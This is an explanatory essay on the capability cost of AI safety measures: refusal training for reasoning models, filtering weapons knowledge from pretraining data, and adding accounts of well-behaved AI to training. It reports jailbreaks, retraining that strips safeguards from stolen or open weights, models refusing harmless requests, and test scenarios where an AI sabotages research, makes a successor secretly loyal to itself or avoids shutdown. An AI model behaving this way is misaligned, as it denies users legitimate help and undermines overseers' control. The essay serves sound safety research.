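$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank of the change can't exceed $r$. With $r = 1$ and a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

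Using low-rank training on the DirectRefusal data, Xue and Mirzasoleiman made three reasoning models about as safe as ordinary training did, while preserving most of their reasoning ability. The smallest model improved, and the other two lost a little on some tests. The researchers didn't test the models against attempts to trick them into answering (jailbreaks). The method didn't work well on an ordinary chat model. Their theory predicts this, because low-rank training should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the skill to preserve is complex.

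Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss in reasoning ability to the safety examples instead. These usually come from another model or from human writers, and their style differs from the trained model's own reasoning. They argue that imitating the examples changes how the model reasons, even on problems unrelated to safety. As the team increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its original ones, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 16%.

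More examples also mean more training, so that experiment can't separate the two explanations. A second experiment separates them better, because the team kept the number of examples at 600 and had the model rewrite a growing share of them in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29% with none rewritten to 66% with all rewritten. The exact figures seem unreliable, since the two experiments give 16% and 29% for what appears to be the same training on 600 original examples. Both explanations could be right, since unfamiliar examples probably require larger changes to the parameters.

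### Two methods that reduced the loss

In the rewriting method, the model first rephrases the reasoning and the answer in each safety example. If the new version runs past 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter replaces it with the original example.

Xie and colleagues tried this mainly on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the 2025 experiment. Its average on four reasoning tests was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal and 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. Rewriting two other safety datasets raised the average from 40.7% to 44.1% for STAR-1 and from 21.1% to 42.3% for R1-ACT. The method therefore recovered much of the loss with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT but little with STAR-1, and the average stayed at least 9 points below its original level with all three. On the 32-billion-parameter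 model, ordinary training cut the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting brought it back to 60.1%.

Rewriting also made the model somewhat less safe. Of 250 jailbreak prompts, 3 succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary DirectRefusal training and 22 after the rewritten version. The average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%, which understates the change for someone worried about determined attackers.

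Combining rewriting with a form of low-rank training worked best. The model scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point, and 98.7% on safety. Low-rank training on the original examples also preserved reasoning, but the three safety scores were exactly the same as before training, so it seems to have taught the model nothing about refusing. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had succeeded with the same dataset but different settings. A developer that checked only the reasoning score would have considered both versions successful.

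*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, which uses reinforcement learning. Another model grades each answer to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer avoid harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. The same training also includes mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

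Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the starting model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the same measure, except that Sun and colleagues count a gain as a tax of zero.

To keep the tax near zero, the method compares two proposed changes to the parameters at every step, $g_s$ to improve safety and $g_r$ to improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

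$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

In a model with two parameters, the reasoning change might be $(1, 0)$, which increases the first parameter, and the safety change $(-1, 2)$. They conflict over the first parameter, so the formula turns the safety change into $(0, 2)$, which leaves that parameter unchanged and still increases the second. This protects reasoning only approximately, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small step and real steps are larger. The researchers prove an upper limit on the resulting loss in reasoning, and the limit is lower when the steps are smaller.

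They tested the method on three small reasoning models and compared it with several others, including ordinary training on STAR-1. These are the average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge:

| Parameters | Starting model | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

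For the middle model, the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They reported no mathematics or coding scores for it.

The paper says the method effectively eliminates the tax, which is roughly true of the averages in the table. But it defines the tax using only reasoning tasks, so refusals of harmless requests don't count. On three sets of harmless requests, many of them chosen because they look dangerous, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% before training and 48% after it. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22%. Judging by its safety scores, the version in the table is the one that refused 48%. For a user such as a virologist, whose legitimate questions can look dangerous, these refusals might well be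 worse than losing a point in mathematics.

### Can safety training cost nothing, or even help?

An older experiment suggested that the loss might disappear as models grew. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of various sizes on people's judgments of which answers were more helpful and less harmful. Small models got worse at a wide range of tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it contained some. The training also made models that already specialised in code better at programming.

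The loss that Huang and colleagues found in a 32-billion-parameter model shows that size alone doesn't prevent it. But Bai and colleagues rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones, while DirectRefusal contains only refusals. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that, in the same kind of training from human feedback that Bai and colleagues used, the loss grew as the model earned higher rewards. Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after training gave the best trade-off between reward and loss.

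Some alignment researchers think the field should look for a "negative alignment tax", meaning safety methods that make a model more capable. They point out that GPT-4 was more useful and better behaved after post-training than before it. If such methods exist, even companies that don't care about safety will adopt them without having to be persuaded to accept a loss in capability.

Critics reply that this compares the wrong models. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful and in some ways more dangerous. It also teaches the model to refuse some instructions, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. To measure how much the refusal training reduces capability, one would have to compare the finished model with one that had the same helpfulness training but no refusal training. The same objection applies to SAVeR². The small gain at 1.5 billion parameters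 may come from practice in mathematics and coding, and a model trained only on those might have gained more. Sun and colleagues compare each step with a step of reasoning training alone when deriving their method, but their benchmark tables compare the result with the starting model.

Another objection is that a safety method that raises capability still has a cost if the company could have raised capability further by spending the same money elsewhere. Critics also doubt that gains on today's models would make a safe advanced system easier to build than a dangerous one. Some argue that human feedback mostly teaches models to avoid mistakes that people can recognise, so its safety benefit is also smaller than measured.

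These objections are good reasons to distrust the phrase "negative tax", but they matter less to a developer choosing whether to adopt a particular method. If the finished model is safer and at least as capable as the one the developer would otherwise release, the developer should use the method, whatever caused the improvement. Several of the later models lost nothing measurable on average, so the evidence does not support the view that a loss is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues, however, define the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and report that a slight drawback remains even after attempts to reduce it.

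### Telling a one-point drop from noise

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that it could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on luck. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The next table applies this to the starting models' scores. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

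| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 3.3 points | ±18 points |
| GPQA | 198 | 0.5 points | ±7 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | ±2.1 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.008 points | ±0.8 points |

DeepSeek32B's 1-point loss with SafeChain was two questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. The 7-point average loss for s1.1-32B is also less certain than it looks. The average gives AIME24 the same weight as MATH500, so three AIME24 problems account for almost half of the loss. The 31-point loss with DirectRefusal is too large to be chance, since the model's correct answers on MATH500 fell from 458 to 244.

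Suppose the model scores about 80% and the developer wants a measured drop of one percentage point to exceed the margin of error. If the two versions of the model answer different questions, the developer needs about 12,000 questions per version. If both answer the same questions and their results differ on a tenth of them, about 4,000 questions are enough.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman averaged the results of eight answers to every question. This reduces the effect of random variation between answers, but not between training runs. Two runs can differ because, for example, they use the training data in a different order, and the only way to measure this variation is to train the model several times. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, comparing one run of each version gives a standard error of 1.4 points.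 With eight runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.5, and a one-point drop begins to be convincing.

Differences between research teams can be much larger. When Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B with the same number of passes and the same learning rate, the model scored 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 48.8% for Huang and colleagues. Testing conditions probably explain part of the gap, because the model's AIME24 score before this training also differed, at 26.7% in one paper and 40% in the other. A developer should not weigh a capability loss reported by another team against a safety benefit measured in its own tests.

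The choice of benchmarks also matters. SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 0.7 points, but the model's score on a competitive programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The drop was ten problems out of 166, which might be chance or a real loss that the average hides. A developer with many programmers among its customers should run a larger coding test before deciding. It should also avoid tests that are too easy to show a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis that found the best models' scores bunched closely together on 29 of 60 common benchmarks. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

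### Rejecting a method without dropping the aim

The 31-point loss in the DirectRefusal result of March 2025 came from teaching one reasoning model to refuse by changing all its parameters to imitate 1,000 nearly identical examples. By July, Xue and Mirzasoleiman had trained other models on the same dataset with little or no loss. A developer that read the March result would have been right to reject that version of the training, but not to give up on teaching models to refuse.

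The training probably also used more examples than it needed. Xie and colleagues found that ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38% to 89%, and the full thousand raised it to 99.5%. They didn't report how well the ten-example model reasoned, but in their other experiment, reasoning accuracy fell steeply as they added examples. The model trained on ten examples still refused about half of a set of harmless requests, so using less data would not have eliminated unnecessary refusals.

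Trying such variations takes little compute on a model of this size. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors. Sun and colleagues needed 1,024 processors for DeepSeek-R1, so a company with a frontier model could try fewer variations. It could test them on smaller models first and try only the best two or three on the large one.

The 22 successful jailbreaks and the low-rank training that taught the model nothing show why each new version needs its own safety test. While the team looks for a better version, it can use the best one it has, or rely on other safeguards if the loss is too great. If several well-designed methods all leave a similar loss, that is much better evidence that the loss comes from the aim itself, and the developer must weigh it against the benefit. Someone who wants to reject a safety measure because of a benchmark score should therefore be able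 to say how many times the team ran the training and which versions it tried that might reduce the loss.

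## Removing weapons knowledge from training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. Someone with a working jailbreak can still extract that knowledge, and so can a thief who copies the model's parameters and trains away the refusals. To avoid both problems, a developer can remove the dangerous text from the pretraining data. Anthropic tried this with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later decided not to rely on it for chemical and biological weapons, partly because a filter broad enough to work would probably make its models much less useful to scientists.

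A data filter scores each document for how harmful it looks, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 1,000 dangerous ones. With a low threshold, the filter might catch 980 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, which is 49,950 harmless documents. With a high threshold, it might catch 700 and wrongly flag 0.5%, or 4,995. The low threshold therefore removes another 280 dangerous documents and about 45,000 more harmless ones. Many of those harmless documents will be about related subjects such as vaccines, because a filter easily confuses them with weapons research. As a result, the model tends to lose capability in biology and chemistry, and an average over general benchmarks may not show the loss.

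### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled examples of harmful and harmless documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate some. Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered questions about weapons to produce the harmful ones. Sonnet was also the best at telling the two kinds apart, but running it over all the pretraining data would have cost too much. The team instead trained a much smaller model to do the filtering, and it was almost as accurate.

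They also tried filtering with both models together. A language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's high accuracy on their artificial documents was misleading because those documents were too unlike real ones. A developer can't judge a filter by its accuracy alone and also has to test a model trained on the filtered data.

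For the main experiment, the team pretrained medium-sized models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents for each. At the threshold they chose, the filter lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that guessed would score 25%. The fall is 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues call it a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

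$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The 33% figure is fairer to the filter, since even a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. But it doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. Assuming both models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered one about 8. The same filter could affect a model that knows 60 or 70 in every 100 quite differently.

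The filtered model showed no significant loss on prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering seemed to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. Overly aggressive filtering reduced chemistry and biology performance most. At the chosen threshold, even a developer that rejects any measure that reduces capability could have adopted the filter.

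### A broader filter on a larger public model

In the same month, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a more detailed study, *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A small language model then checked the flagged documents and removed those that looked dangerous. On one set of test documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, as might be expected from a list that includes terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

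The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed every document that the list of terms flagged, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it added the second check, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The team also replaced the removed documents with cleared ones, so the weakly filtered data still contained plenty of harmless biology.

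| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, with all four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models had to rate each answer separately, both filters brought the score close to guessing. When the models saw all four answers together, the strong filter cut the score above guessing by 42% and the weak one by 50%, compared with 33% in Anthropic's experiment. Models can score higher on this form of the test without knowing the biology, because the options can contain clues. On the full set of biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models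 could all answer from the options alone. Chen and colleagues used questions from the same benchmark, so such clues may have affected their scores too.

The model trained with the weak filter scored 1.8 points higher on average, probably for reasons that have little to do with filtering. Nearly all of the gain comes from the language test Lambada, where scores also jumped by 8 to 10 points when the team gave finished models extra practice on multiple-choice questions. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is more likely to reflect a real loss of capability, and the weak filter avoided nearly all of it. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, and one of them later said filtering had not notably reduced those scores. Building and running the two-stage filter would add less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

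Filtering did best when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. They retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology papers, and filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred. One of these, circuit breaking, is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It matched or beat filtering on some tests before retraining, but unlike filtering, it quickly lost its effect when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

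The 10,000-step attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker with the right data could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to get than the computing time. They note that the original benchmark and its collection of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

### Why Anthropic relied on another safeguard

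Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided against filtering chemical and biological weapons knowledge out of training data. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that nobody can use a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model to extract knowledge it doesn't have.

Wei argued partly that the benefit was weak, because removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. He expected this to become a bigger problem as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. He wrote that Anthropic had also tried to filter that kind of data, but that this didn't give it enough assurance.

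The loss of capability began with broader filters, which had mixed results. Wei thought that making them work would probably mean removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. The models would then be much less useful for science, and the company wasn't sure the reduction in risk would justify that.

Anthropic also had a substitute, its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. Wei thought they gave strong protection, and the company could easily update them against new jailbreaks or adapt them to other threats.

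Anthropic therefore had different reasons for rejecting the two kinds of filter. The narrow filter removed almost no capability, so the reason must have been that it did too little. The broad filter might have done more, but Wei expected it to cause a large loss of capability. Chen and colleagues sounded more hopeful, but their results are compatible with his account, because a fall of 2.9 points on a test of dangerous knowledge could be the kind of small effect he meant.

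His reasoning is closest to the expected-value standard and puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the filter. Under the gross disproportion standard, Anthropic would have had to show that the loss to science was several times the filter's benefit, and Wei estimated neither. The classifiers would make that easier to show because they reduce the benefit a filter can add.

Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon, 900 through the company's own service and 100 with a stolen copy of the model. On its own, a data filter that defeats a third of all attempts would stop 333. If the company also uses classifiers that stop 95% of the attempts through its service, 45 of those attempts remain, and the filter stops 15 of them. The classifiers don't affect the stolen copy, so the filter still stops 33 of the 100 attempts there. The filter's added benefit therefore drops from 333 attempts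 to 48, which makes the break-even point about seven times as high.

In this invented example, only a tenth of the attempts involve the stolen copy, but they account for about two thirds of the benefit the data filter adds. The risk of theft therefore matters a lot to this decision, and a company that is confident nobody can steal its model has much less reason to filter. Wei mentioned theft as a point in favour of filtering but didn't say how much weight Anthropic gave it.

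He also limited his conclusion to this threat. He didn't rule out removing material on subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how to control AI systems, which a misaligned model might use against its overseers.

### What the critics wanted to know

One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers welcomed Wei's account but thought the field needed more evidence before it rejected filtering. He wanted to know how much ordinary scientific knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or something more careful. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or expert-designed practical tasks, and whether the company had trained models with the broader filters or only extrapolated from simpler experiments.

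His most practical question was what Anthropic had replaced the removed text with. In his own project, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Anthropic may have tried this too. If it didn't, its estimate of the capability loss could be much too high, for the same reason that DirectRefusal overestimated the loss from refusal training.

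Another critic pointed out that much of Wei's argument predicted what stronger models and broader filters would do. He also suspected that Anthropic was holding filtering to a higher standard than other safeguards. That would be a mistake if the company wanted several layers of defence, since a layer can be worth having even if it would be inadequate alone. But "not enough assurance" is a fair objection if the company hoped filtering would let it drop another safeguard. One participant in the discussion claimed, without giving a source, that Anthropic had filtered data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the danger level that triggers the company's stricter safeguards, and that the results were inconclusive.

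Outsiders have little evidence for checking such claims. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that companies keep their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. A safety-focused developer that rejects a measure because it reduces capability could at least publish the size of the reduction. For filtering, it would need only two figures for each threshold, one for dangerous knowledge and one for ordinary biology.

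### Does filtering work better on larger models?

A more precise filter would lose less science. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about growing vegetables might mention salmonella in one sentence, and their method can hide that sentence while keeping the rest. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

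Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. To compare models of different sizes, they estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, it was less than 1/7,000 of the power they had used. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. By this measure, both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

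A factor of 7,000 sounds enormous, but it comes from a curve on which computing power has to increase a great deal for a small improvement. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which measures the cost of removing biology in a similar way, uses the formula

$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta},$$

where $\ell$ is the model's average prediction error (its loss), $C$ is the computing power spent on training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers estimate from unfiltered models. If $\beta$ were 0.05, a factor of 7,000 would mean that the error on medical text was 56% higher, and a factor of 30 would mean that it was 19% higher. The same arithmetic makes small capability costs look larger. An error only 1% higher on ordinary biology would be equivalent to losing 18% of the computing power. A developer should therefore use the same unit for the benefit and the cost, or the comparison will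 favour whichever it has converted into computing power.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend for virology in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones of the same size as both grew, but larger filtered models were still better at virology than smaller filtered ones. A developer worried about weapons cares mainly about how much help the model can give, and that could keep rising even while the gap widens.

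None of these experiments used a frontier model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Some of Wei's critics and defenders had argued about the same possibility, but neither side had evidence from large models.

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might also fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, and hardly any ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

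### A separate model for scientists

Most chatbot users never need advanced virology. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who questioned Wei suggested making two models from one filtered pretraining run. More than 99% of users would get the filtered model, and the developer would offer registered biologists a copy trained further on the removed text. The researcher guessed that the filtered model might be good enough for students up to the first year of a doctorate.

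This considerably weakens Wei's main objection to broad filtering, which was the loss of scientific usefulness. With two models, vetted scientists would lose little, but students, scientists outside recognised institutions, and anyone else with a good reason to ask but no easy way to register would still be worse off. The developer would also have to pay for the extra training and the vetting, and guard the unfiltered version against theft.

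Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users, with most of the training shared between them. They found that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing subject reasonably efficiently, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and says that training two separate frontier models would be prohibitively expensive. The expense is a good objection to pretraining both models from scratch, which Rathi and Radford do not propose.

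Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, have tested another way to avoid the second training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general knowledge to predict the next word, but training updates mostly or only the virology neurons. The developer can later delete those neurons for ordinary users and keep them for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 versions of the model.

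In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, deleting the extra neurons removed the knowledge almost as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues also removed the subject labels from half of the training data, which is closer to what a developer would face with real web pages. Their method then removed more of the sensitive knowledge than filtering did, because the filter let the unlabelled text through, while the extra neurons still absorbed much of what the model learned from it.

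These tests measured only how well the models predict text, so they don't show how well a finished assistant would work in a laboratory or how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. If that is true of biological weapons, Wei would still have to choose between a weak filter and one that makes the model less capable.

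### Knowledge that a model can look up

Wei's point about tools has good experimental support. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about weapons-related biology and gave the models, with each question, a paper abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models then did well, like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several kinds of attack. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

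One can argue that filtering is redundant. If a model can look up dangerous information, the developer needs to stop it from using what it finds, such as with classifiers or further training. Once that safeguard works, it should also stop the model from using what it learned from its training data.

The argument assumes that the other safeguard works equally well with and without filtering. Rathi and Radford expect classifiers to work better on a filtered model, because the model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, giving the classifier much more to detect. Similarly, one reply in a discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues argued that a user who wants help with a weapon might have to supply a lot of virology text, which the developer could notice before the model gave any dangerous instructions. Together, the two safeguards might therefore add more protection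 than the invented example of 1,000 attempts suggests, though nobody in these exchanges had measured how much more.

O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can find the information with a search tool could often read it without the model's help. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if the attacker needs a model to explain a paper or combine several. They also suggest that a company could give its filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when serving trustworthy users, which would be simpler than maintaining a second model.

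### Models that anyone can download

The case for filtering is much stronger for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes. Anyone can run the model on their own computer without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can't use Wei's preferred substitute, so filtering keeps nearly all of its benefit. In the example with 1,000 attempts, every attempt would be like the ones with the stolen copy, so the filter would stop 333 instead of 48.

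According to Fortune, OpenAI said in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had removed harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, from the training data with the same filters it had used for GPT-4o. A press release from AE Studio quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as naming AE Studio's work with Anthropic among methods that may be promising for making open-weight models safer.

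Loss of capability may be harder to avoid when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't restrict a published full version to vetted scientists. It could publish the filtered model and offer the full one only through its own service. But filtering a specialised biology model's training data may remove material close to the model's purpose. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses open-weight models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA and protein sequences and can speed up biological research. Their developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse, even though anyone who downloads such a model can train it further.

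## Adding accounts of well-behaved AI to training data

Instead of removing text from the training data, a developer can add accounts of well-behaved AI. Much of what people have written about AI, in science fiction and in research on AI risk, describes machines that deceive or attack humans. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how the AI systems in it usually behave. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may act the way those systems do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is real, adding accounts of well-behaved AI should make a model safer.

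Tests on a commercial model provide some evidence for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character, and that under another name the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining.

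### The experiment

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text in a final stage. The baseline model started from the unfiltered model of the *Deep Ignorance* study. For a second model, the team removed nearly all text about AI. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

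To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always offers something appealing, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown.

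For each of the 2,671 questions based on blogs and podcasts, other language models invented about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a situation like the one in the question chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and stories, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, to check whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

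All the models then had the same post-training, on pairs of better and worse answers and about two million example conversations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before, matched questions | Before, textbook questions | After, matched questions | After, textbook questions |
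|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

For the last row, the team trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from invented documents, and then post-trained it. The resulting model behaved about as well as the one that had seen eleven times as much invented text throughout training. A developer could therefore try the method on a model it has already pretrained.

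The third row doesn't fit the hypothesis well. After post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the baseline. But when the team added such documents only near the end of training, the model behaved worse than the baseline, at about 42%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, but they have no clear explanation.

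### Is the capability cost larger than the noise?

The next table gives the models' scores after post-training. "Final stage" means the team added the documents only to the last 50 billion tokens, and "very end" is the late version from the previous table.

| Benchmark | No documents | Throughout | Final stage | Very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
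| ARC Easy (school science) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and letters) | 33% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49.3% | 44.7% | 47.1% | 47.4% |

Tice and colleagues report a loss of 2 to 4 points, which they got by subtracting rounded averages. Recalculating the averages from the individual scores gives losses of 4.6, 2.1 and 1.9 points.

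Some of the differences are too large to be explained by which questions the tests happened to include. ARC Easy and PIQA each have about 2,000 questions, and the model that had the documents throughout training lost 11 points on each. The PIQA result is worse than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. The 6-point drop on MMLU in the other two versions is also much larger than the sampling error.

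However, each model comes from a single training run, and results seem to vary a lot between runs. The model trained throughout on accounts of badly behaved AI did just as poorly on PIQA, at 54%, so the loss can hardly come from training on accounts of good behaviour. When the team added the good documents to data from which it had removed text about AI, PIQA stayed at 66% and ARC Easy at 84%, but GSM8K fell to 24%. If the documents damaged a particular skill, one would expect the same skill to suffer both times. Compared with the model trained on the filtered data alone, the average score fell by 1.1 points when the documents were added throughout training, rose by 0.6 when they were added in the final stage, and barely changed when they were added at the very end.

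So the true capability loss could be 4 or 5 points, or close to zero. The researchers suggest two causes for the drop other than the documents' content. The people who assembled the web text had tuned it to raise scores on four of these benchmarks, so mixing in almost anything else might lower them. Adding documents throughout also changed the order of the rest of the training data.

Training one of these models from scratch costs about $35,000, which is a lot for a small research group to spend repeatedly. Repeating the late version would be much cheaper because it needs only the extra billion tokens and the post-training, about 1% of the tokens in a full run. Several such runs, with and without the documents, would show whether a 1.9-point loss is real.

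### Why the benefit may not carry over

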